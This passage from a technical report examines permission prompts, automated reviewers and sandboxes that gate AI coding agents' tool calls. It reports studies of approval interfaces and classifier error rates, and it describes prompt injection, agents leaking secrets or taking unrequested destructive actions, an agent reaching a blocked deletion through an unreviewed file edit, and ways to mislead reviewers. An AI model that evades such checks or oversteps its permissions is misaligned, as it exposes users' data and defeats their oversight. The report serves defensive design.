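
A user who accepts "always allow" gives up all the protection that later prompts would have provided. By the same rule, the permission is worth granting if *p* × *r* × *L*, averaged over the calls it covers, is smaller than *c*. A permission for one test command covers calls that are nearly all alike, but a permission for any shell command covers thousands of harmless calls and a few disastrous ones. The user who grants the broader permission is usually thinking only of the harmless call on the screen.

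The host should suggest the narrowest permission that would have prevented the recent prompts. If the user has approved three emails to the same client, the host could offer to allow emails to that client rather than all use of the email tool.

The host should also check the patterns when a standing permission covers the call. Permission to email the client makes the client an acceptable recipient, but it does not allow the agent to attach a file of passwords. Similarly, the gate built by Zhao and colleagues lets users add their own rules but not override a built-in block.

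When the user approves a match, the host should record exactly what they approved. Suppose the agent wants to send the error log to a supplier after reading the secrets file, and the user agrees. The approval should cover only that version of the log, that supplier and that task. If the agent later changes the attachment, the approval no longer applies.

Few systems make it easy to take permissions back. Only two of the 21 systems in the April survey, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator policy, supported narrowing access after it was granted. No product showed users how much access they had granted over a session. Michael and Roesner found that only six of 21 systems proposed in research clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an old session restored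 them.

Neither survey offers evidence on how long a permission should last, but the decision rule suggests which events should end one. A permission rests on an estimate of *p* at the time the user granted it, so it should lapse when something raises *p* considerably, such as an update that changes what a tool can do, a new recipient, or untrusted content entering a session that had none. It is also sensible to end a permission when the task ends, because the user judged the call as part of that task. A reopened session should start without its old permissions.

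For recurring work, the host can set a time limit on permissions so that forgotten ones expire. Renewals also interrupt the user, but often much less than asking each time. If an agent sends 20 routine reports a day, a week-long permission replaces 100 prompts with one over five working days. The renewal prompt could list how often the agent used the permission and for which recipients, and the host could let unused permissions expire without asking. If nobody is available to renew a permission for an agent that works overnight, the host should hold the call until morning, which has the same effect as refusing it until then.

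## What should a prompt about a sequence show?

A prompt should help the user tell a harmful sequence from a harmless one. Most prompts in current products contain too little information for that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports an April 2026 survey in which ChatGPT Actions and Manus asked for permission with almost no context, and Claude Code showed the raw command. The most informative displays, such as line-by-line previews of changes, appeared with file edits and plans, but most prompts are about single commands.

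Even the exact command may not tell the user what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run any code in the script. A prompt about a sequence also has to show how the pending call relates to earlier ones.

### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the actions were harmful. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some took up to 12 steps.

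The simplest interface showed only a short description of the action. The next added the exact arguments of the tool call. The log interface also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in time order. The last, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant events and stated their combined consequence.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
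|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the consequence statement approved fewer than half as many harmful requests as people who saw the bare prompt. Adding the information, without organising it, accounted for nearly three-quarters of that drop.

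The evidence that the consequence statement improves on the log is much weaker. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the statement. After adjusting for differences such as task type and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement reduced approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement may therefore have prevented many harmful approvals or none. The researchers did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

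The effect on harmless requests is also uncertain. Volunteers approved 105 of 120 with the log and 103 with the statement, and the adjusted interval runs from 10.9 points fewer approvals with the statement to 7.5 points more. The time saving of about five seconds per decision is slightly better supported, since its interval just excludes zero.

In 12-step workflows, where a log is hardest to read, people approved 20 of 60 harmful requests with the log and 13 of 60 with the statement. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each interface. For example, an agent might copy a password into its notes, summarise the notes in a report and attach the report to an email. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better, though they haven't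 tested either.

### Four design principles

The researchers built the consequence interface on four principles:

- Restate the user's own restriction word for word, so that the user doesn't have to remember it.
- Show the exact action, with the tool, the file and the recipient as the host recorded them.
- State the combined consequence of the action and the earlier steps that matter.
- Link each claim to the recorded events behind it, and show where the record is incomplete.

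In the running example, suppose the user has asked the agent to repair the web application and keep all passwords inside the company. The agent packs the secrets file into an archive and tries to email it to a supplier. A bare prompt could look like this:

```
The agent wants to email the supplier's support desk.

[Approve]   [Deny]
```

A prompt based on the four principles could look like this:

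```
Send this email outside your company?

You wrote:   "Fix the error that stops the web application from
             starting. Keep all passwords inside the company."

Action:      Send email to help@supplier.example
Attachment:  diagnostics.zip                        [View email]

Consequence: The attachment contains your secrets file. Sending it
             would give the supplier your database password and
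             the keys for your online services.

Evidence:    Call 3: the agent read the secrets file      [Open]
             Call 4: the agent put it in diagnostics.zip  [Open]

[Don't send]   [Edit]   [Send once]
```

The second prompt leaves the user to judge whether the email is a violation. Hossain and colleagues did the same in their study, because a verdict would have given participants who saw the consequence statement a fact that wasn't in the log. In practice, a user may have a good reason to send a file that matches a pattern.

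If the user hasn't set any restriction, the host can quote the original request. A user who asked only for a repair can then notice that the request didn't include sending anything to a supplier.

The host should also claim only what it can confirm. In this example, it recorded the agent putting the file into the archive. If the agent had instead read the secrets and then written the email itself, the lineage record couldn't show which earlier text the agent had used. An accurate prompt would then read: "The agent read your secrets file before writing this email. The host cannot confirm whether the email contains anything from the file."

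### When is a longer prompt worthwhile?

Half the requests in the study were harmful. Harmful requests are far rarer in everyday use, and people miss rare dangers more often. The volunteers also weren't risking their own files or money. The approval rates in the table don't reliably predict how many harmful requests a working developer would approve, although the ranking of the interfaces could still hold.

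People also took about twice as long to answer the prompt with the consequence statement as the bare prompt, and their reported workload on a standard questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0. A host that showed the longer prompt before every tool call would probably tire its users quickly.

The example values from the previous section give a rough idea of when the extra time is justified. Repairing a leak took 50 hours, and wrongly blocking a harmless call wasted 20 minutes. Compared with people who saw the bare prompt, those who saw the consequence statement took 17 seconds longer to decide and rejected about six more of every 100 harmless requests. Together, the slower decisions and extra rejections add about 87 seconds per request. But people who saw the statement also stopped about 31 more of every 100 harmful requests, saving an average of about 15 hours per harmful request. The longer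 prompt is therefore worthwhile if at least about one request in 640 is harmful.

If one case in 1,000 is an attack, showing the longer prompt for every case fails this test. Showing it only when the lineage monitor raises an alarm easily passes, because about one in 48 of those alarms would be true. If the benefit in ordinary use were only a quarter of what it was in the study, the threshold would be about one in 160. The lineage monitor's alarms would still justify the longer prompt, but alarms from the five generic rules no longer would, because only about one in 419 of them would be true.

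### Clear summaries can create false confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks before irreversible actions. In the first study, participants used its normal display, a long list of steps and summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Only three participants noticed.

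The researchers then tried three shorter summaries. People recognised wrong answers least often with a flowchart of the agent's steps (39%) and most often with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (65%). The tasks differed between the designs, which may explain part of the gap.

The new display in the final study combined the list with the full record of steps and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the old. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

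With so few people, the interval for the time saving includes no effect, and the interval for the higher confidence barely excludes it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. The check marks reflected the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete also got one.

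In the ledger study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log. But the study assumed that every statement was correct. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and they propose testing this with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Like the overconfident programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' eye-tracking study, users may not realise that they need to look further.

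Until someone runs that test, the host should avoid reassuring symbols and keep its statements narrow. "The host has no record of private data in this file" is better than "This file is safe", because the record may be incomplete.

### Text from the host's record

The agent shouldn't write the prompt, because it may have misunderstood its own action or be following planted instructions. It could describe the secrets email as "sending diagnostic data to support", which is true but leaves out the passwords. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested 15 language models as approvers, with no human participants. The models caught 98% of attacks when the prompt was based on the actual call and 30% when it was based on the agent's description.

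The host should also base the consequence statement on the lineage record rather than on names the agent chose. An agent can call a file "totals.csv" even if it contains raw invoice rows. The prompt should still show the name because the user may need to find the file.

The Model Context Protocol recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. The inputs show the exact action but not the earlier calls in the sequence, so the host has to add those to the prompt.

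### Approving one exact action

An accurate prompt offers little protection if the agent can change the action after the user approves it. Banks have a similar problem with payments. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the bank's authentication code be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code.

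A host can protect approvals in the same way. It computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the input changes, from the complete call. The input must include the recipients, the text and the contents of any attachments, because an agent can rewrite a file without changing its name. If *H* is the fingerprint function, the host runs a call only when

*H*(call about to run) = *H*(call the user approved).

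If the fingerprints differ, the host matches the changed call against the patterns again and, if necessary, shows a new prompt.

The situation can also change while the call stays the same. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested bank transfers in Agno, a toolkit for building agents. The user approved a transfer on the condition that a set reserve remained in the account. Another payment then went through, which meant the transfer would break that condition, but Agno still carried it out in all four approved cases. In four other cases, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but the first transfer went ahead before Agno processed the new message. An approval should therefore include its conditions, and the host should check immediately before the call runs that they still hold and that the user hasn't withdrawn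 approval.

Some programs don't act on the user's answer. Deng and colleagues replayed 59 public workflows for the automation tool n8n, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Four carried out the action after the user chose "Reject". Three of these never checked the answer, and one of them published a social media post anyway. The fourth followed its rejection branch but recorded the request as approved.

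Approved actions may also not be carried out. After a pause, CrewAI, another toolkit, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. In a separate test, three language models took none of 300 rejected actions but left seven of 300 approved ones unfinished, in some cases because they asked for approval again. Asking again adds a needless prompt even when the user has already answered carefully. Developers should test both approval and rejection and check what the program did, since a record of the user's click doesn't show whether the program followed it.

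### Choices beyond yes and no

A prompt about a sequence needs choices with clearer limits than "always allow":

| Choice | What it permits | Use in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | Only the exact call in the prompt | The supplier really does need the file |
| Allow for this task | Similar calls with the same kind of data and the same recipient, until the task ends | The supplier needs several versions of the error log |
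| Edit | Nothing until the host has checked the edited call | The user replaces the secrets file with the error log |
| Refuse | Nothing | The user doesn't want to send anything |

The host can leave some choices out of a prompt. The sample prompt about the secrets file omits "allow for this task" because that choice would let the agent send the passwords again without asking.

When the agent asked for approval, four of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only approving or rejecting the action. Users have to see an email before they can edit it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 students using a general-purpose agent, and nearly all were dissatisfied with the email task because the agent sent the message without showing it to them. Some of them also wanted no interruptions while the agent searched for files.

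A refusal can also be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the user refuses the email, the agent might upload the archive to a file-sharing site instead. The host could offer a second kind of refusal, "Don't send this file anywhere", and enforce it for the rest of the task.

They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may simply be tired. Two of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed update their policies from the user's answers but give users no way to prevent or undo those updates. A host should widen a permission only when the user explicitly asks for this.

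### Approving a plan

A host can also ask the user to approve a plan before the agent starts, which replaces many prompts with one. People seem willing to reject plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve the plan and later the finished code.

But a plan leaves out details that determine whether a call is harmful. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the arguments of a later call. In the running example, the plan might be "find the fault, repair it and contact the supplier if necessary". A careful user could approve this plan without knowing the agent would attach the secrets file. The agent may not know either, because it hasn't opened the file yet.

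A sensible-looking plan can also mislead people. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. They easily misjudged how much to trust an agent when its plan seemed plausible. Participants in the summary study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

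Plan approval works better when the plan sets limits that the host can enforce. Under the payment rules, when a payer approves a batch of online payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the named payees. An approved plan could likewise name the files the agent may send and the people who may receive them. The agent could then email the error log to the supplier without another prompt. If it tried to attach the secrets file, the call would fall outside the plan, and the host would ask again and show the actual attachment in the prompt.

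## Can an automated reviewer take over most approvals?

A host can send a pending call to an automated reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place whether to approve it. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It began as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans in August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs and organisations with special settings for US health data still start in manual mode, where the user answers the prompts.

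### How auto mode decides

Only some calls reach the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Claude Code goes through three steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. **The user's own rules.** A rule can allow a call, deny it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that would let the agent run any code, such as permission for all Python commands, because the classifier would never see the most dangerous commands.
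2. **Reading and editing.** The agent can use read-only tools and edit files in the project folder without review, apart from some protected files. Anthropic's reason for exempting edits is that developers can inspect them later in the project's version history.
3. **The classifier.** It reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the start of a subagent.

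The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is told to block when in doubt and gives a one-word answer, block or allow. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage blocks a call, the classifier gets the same text again, except that the last instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding. Because the rest of the text is unchanged, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

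The classifier evaluates a command by what it would do rather than how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the script's contents, which it has from the earlier call. It can therefore catch some sequences that a rule about single commands would miss.

### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. It doesn't see the agent's prose or the results of tool calls. Leaving out the prose prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user has already approved. Leaving out the results protects against prompt injection, because planted instructions usually arrive in a web page or file that a tool returns. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

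Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier caught fewer overeager actions when it also got the prose and the results. When it got only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

As a result, the classifier often can't identify where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

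This matters even more for risky sequences. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the requests that Claude Code sends to the classifier also omit read-only lookups such as file reads. Suppose the agent opens the secrets file with the file-reading tool and then emails its contents to a supplier. The classifier can detect a recognisable password in the pending call, but if the agent has reworded or encoded the secrets, the classifier has no record of the read that would make the email suspicious. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review instead, and Claude Code denies a call if the server returns no verdict.

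Auto mode checks what passes between agents. A subagent sees the main agent's request in place of the user's message, so anything the main agent asks for would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the request before the subagent starts. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end, but if it finds a problem then, the only effect is a warning added to the subagent's report.

### After a refusal

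When the classifier blocks a call, Claude gets the refusal as the call's result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, Claude therefore usually has to retry only once. Users can also open a list of recently blocked calls and approve one for Claude to retry.

If the automated reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Scripted runs have no user to ask. At launch, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached the limit, but now it only denies the call and lets Claude continue. This lets a long job continue despite a series of false alarms, but a hijacked agent can also keep trying variations.

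Users can set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. The restriction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, but a fixed "deny" rule stays in force.

### Error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

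| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it lets through some dangerous calls that the first stage caught. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the full classifier would block about five harmless calls for each dangerous one it blocked. This ratio is far better than that of the pattern matchers described earlier, although the tests differ too much for a precise comparison.

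The 17% is uncertain because it comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, since an employee refused each of the 52 or somebody flagged it afterwards. The classifier might find unnoticed actions harder to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared code history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

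The current rules are stricter about consent. To clear a block, the user's message has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that Claude will overwrite. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* also describes "hard deny" rules, which no message from the user can override. The built-in one covers sending data outside. This suits the secrets email, because the classifier can't let it through by misjudging consent. A user who wants to send the file has to leave auto mode or send it personally. Anthropic's August post on auto mode gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so it isn't clear how much the stricter rules have helped.

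### Harm in real sessions

The comparison mentioned earlier also comes from the August post: 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions contained serious unrequested harm. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

These are percentages of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, so they depend on what triggers a flag. Suppose 24 of 10,000 sessions in each mode ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if attempts that auto mode had already blocked also triggered flags. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions needed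 to check.

Manual sessions may also have involved riskier work, since Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode isn't much worse than manual approval in practice, but we can't conclude from it that auto mode prevented more than half of the harm.

### Outside tests

Three outside groups have tested auto mode, two of them for Anthropic:

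- **Apollo Research**, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but on a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version also caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed.
- **Trajectory Labs** ran the 720 prompt injection attempts described in the first section, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Since only 0.09% had succeeded with permission checks off, the test had little room to show what auto mode adds.
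- **The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich** supplied the only independent test of the three. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs", and auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions.

The 81% is much higher than Anthropic's 17% partly because more than a third of the actions that changed anything were file edits, which the classifier never reviews. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it edited the project file that listed them, with the same effect. The normal commands were hard to find in the test environment, which made such edits more likely.

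But auto mode also missed 70% of the unsafe actions that the classifier did review and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, for example two jobs with nearly identical names and different owners. They caution that neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work. Still, the result fits Anthropic's own finding about consent. A classifier that doesn't see tool results has little chance of telling who owns a job. The test used one model in April 2026, and Anthropic has since added several rules about deleting things the user didn't name.

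### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines a reviewer with a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. Codex works inside the sandbox without review. To act outside it, such as by contacting a website or editing files elsewhere, Codex requests approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes only who reviews a request and gives Codex no additional access.

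Unlike auto mode's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, so it could look up who owns job abc123. However, instructions planted in a tool result can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

After a refusal, the agent has to find a substantially safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes through the reviewer again, and some refusals can't be overridden.

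*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect on prompts with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 prompts. Much of the low prompt count is due to the sandbox, since most actions never needed a decision.

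In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code or stealing data. When the tests also covered destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses minor. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Users approve some requests they should refuse, so the remaining 0.9% is not exactly a false-alarm rate.

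Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. A deceptive model could also write a harmless-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. In the Trajectory Labs tests, Auto-review reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI released a new version shortly afterwards, so the current rate may differ.

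### Should a model replace the user's approval?

Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, from May 2026, that human judgment is indispensable. They give five reasons:

- Requests such as "fix this bug" are too vague to check an action against.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a perfect model couldn't infer it.
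- An attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that judges it.
- A rule or approval from the user is more reliable than a model's guess about what the user wants.
- None of the 21 products they surveyed in April relied on a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent.

The first two reasons are convincing. Most of auto mode's misses involve consent, and better models can't recover a preference that the user never expressed, though they can recognise that the request is ambiguous and ask the user.

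The third depends partly on design. Auto mode's classifier never reads the web page or email that hijacked the agent, which makes it much harder to attack than a reviewer that reads everything. But it does read CLAUDE.md, and a repository the user downloads could include such a file. An attacker can also make a harmful call look ordinary, as in Willison's example of a malicious package disguised as test setup.

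The fourth reason is true of fixed rules, which the host applies the same way every time, but it is much weaker for clicks on a prompt. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked most of them. A person may know what they want and still approve something else because they didn't read the prompt.

The fifth reason is out of date. Auto mode was available as a preview when the survey ended, and it is now the default in Claude Code. Its classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, the kind of check the survey found in no product. People still have a role in these products, since users write rules and get prompts after repeated refusals. Wang and colleagues themselves propose that models filter out the clear cases and draft policies while people keep the final say. The remaining dispute is mainly about who should decide the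 unclear cases.

Michael and Roesner agree that users need control, but they prefer predictable enforcement by ordinary program code to more prompts or the opaque automated reviewers they found in commercial products. They argue that a product must disclose when and how a model makes permission decisions.

This criticism applies less to the coding tools than to the chat products. Users of Claude Code can print the classifier's rules and add their own in plain English, and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy. But a refusal in Claude Code usually names only the rule that matched, without explaining why it matched. An exception added by one developer can also override an ordinary block rule set by the company. Only hard denials and fixed "deny" rules can't be overridden this way.

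Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that the alternative, in practice, is a tired user or no checks at all. That doesn't mean a model is better than a careful person, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice makes sense if the person knows the system and has time to study the change, but it would achieve little if the change arrived as one more prompt in a long session.

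### What a sandbox can and can't prevent

A sandbox restricts commands without judging their intent. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes settings that let the user choose which files and internet domains shell commands may use. The operating system enforces those limits on each command and every program it starts, so a script that hides an upload is no harder to stop than one that uploads openly. Codex goes further by switching off the agent's network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

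The sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any private keys it can read, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Within the sandbox's limits, the agent can still do damage, such as deleting the user's uncommitted work or sending data to an attacker's account on a permitted service, as in the Claude Cowork case. Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands, so it doesn't stop the agent from emailing secrets through a separate mail tool. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine covers more, but the agent can still leak data through a mail service it is allowed to reach.

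Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new task may need access to another folder or domain. Claude Code now uses its classifier to help with this. The agent lists the domains a command needs, the classifier reviews them with the command, and the sandbox allows access to them for that command only.

### Combining the three

Patterns, reviewers and sandboxes fail for different reasons, so a host can use each where the others are weak:

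| Safeguard | Main strength | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | Apply known rules consistently and use the session's history | Combinations nobody listed, and harm that depends on the meaning of text |
| Automated reviewer | Can judge unfamiliar commands against the user's request | Misread consent, manipulation, and calls that skip review |
| Sandbox | Limits even hidden or unforeseen commands | Harm within the limits, and tools that run outside it |

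How the host connects the patterns to the reviewer makes a large difference. Suppose it uses the lineage monitor built by Hossain and colleagues, which caught 89.2% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, and a reviewer with auto mode's launch figures of 83% and 0.4%. If their errors were independent, the results would be:

| Arrangement | Dangerous calls stopped | Harmless calls stopped |
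|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either objects | 98% | 4.6% |
| Refuse only if both object | 74% | 0.02% |

The rates come from different tests, and the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figures would be less favourable. Still, requiring both the monitor and the reviewer to object nearly eliminates false alarms, and the host saves money by calling the reviewer only when a pattern matches. However, this arrangement misses every attack that no pattern covers. Letting either one refuse is safer but keeps all the monitor's false alarms.

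A host can respond to a match according to how accurate the pattern is. If an accurate pattern matches, such as one that finds the secrets file inside an outgoing archive, the host can refuse the call and not let the reviewer overrule the refusal. Claude Code's "deny" rules already work this way, though they match single calls rather than sequences. If a less accurate pattern matches, the host can pass the match to the reviewer as evidence. The reviewer should still check risky calls that match no pattern.

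Claude Code lets a developer supply such evidence by attaching a note to a tool call's result. The classifier treats the note as information from the application. After the agent opens the secrets file, the note could record that the session now contains passwords, without repeating anything from the file. This would inform the classifier of the read without exposing it to text that an attacker might have planted. The developer would need to test that the note reaches the classifier for file reads, since the classifier normally doesn't receive those calls.

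Fixed rules are more important in Claude Code's recent "Code Mode" feature, where the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs, but doesn't review the individual calls. Fixed "deny" and "ask" rules still apply to each call, so a pattern matcher that checks calls at the same point as these rules could stop a harmful call whose arguments are known only once the program is running.

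In the running example, the sandbox would stop a shell command from uploading the secrets to an unknown server. If the agent used the mail tool instead, the lineage pattern could block an attachment made from the secrets file, and the reviewer could catch a password in the message text. The host would need to ask the user only when the evidence was unclear, for example when the agent had read the secrets and then tried to send the supplier an error log that might contain them.
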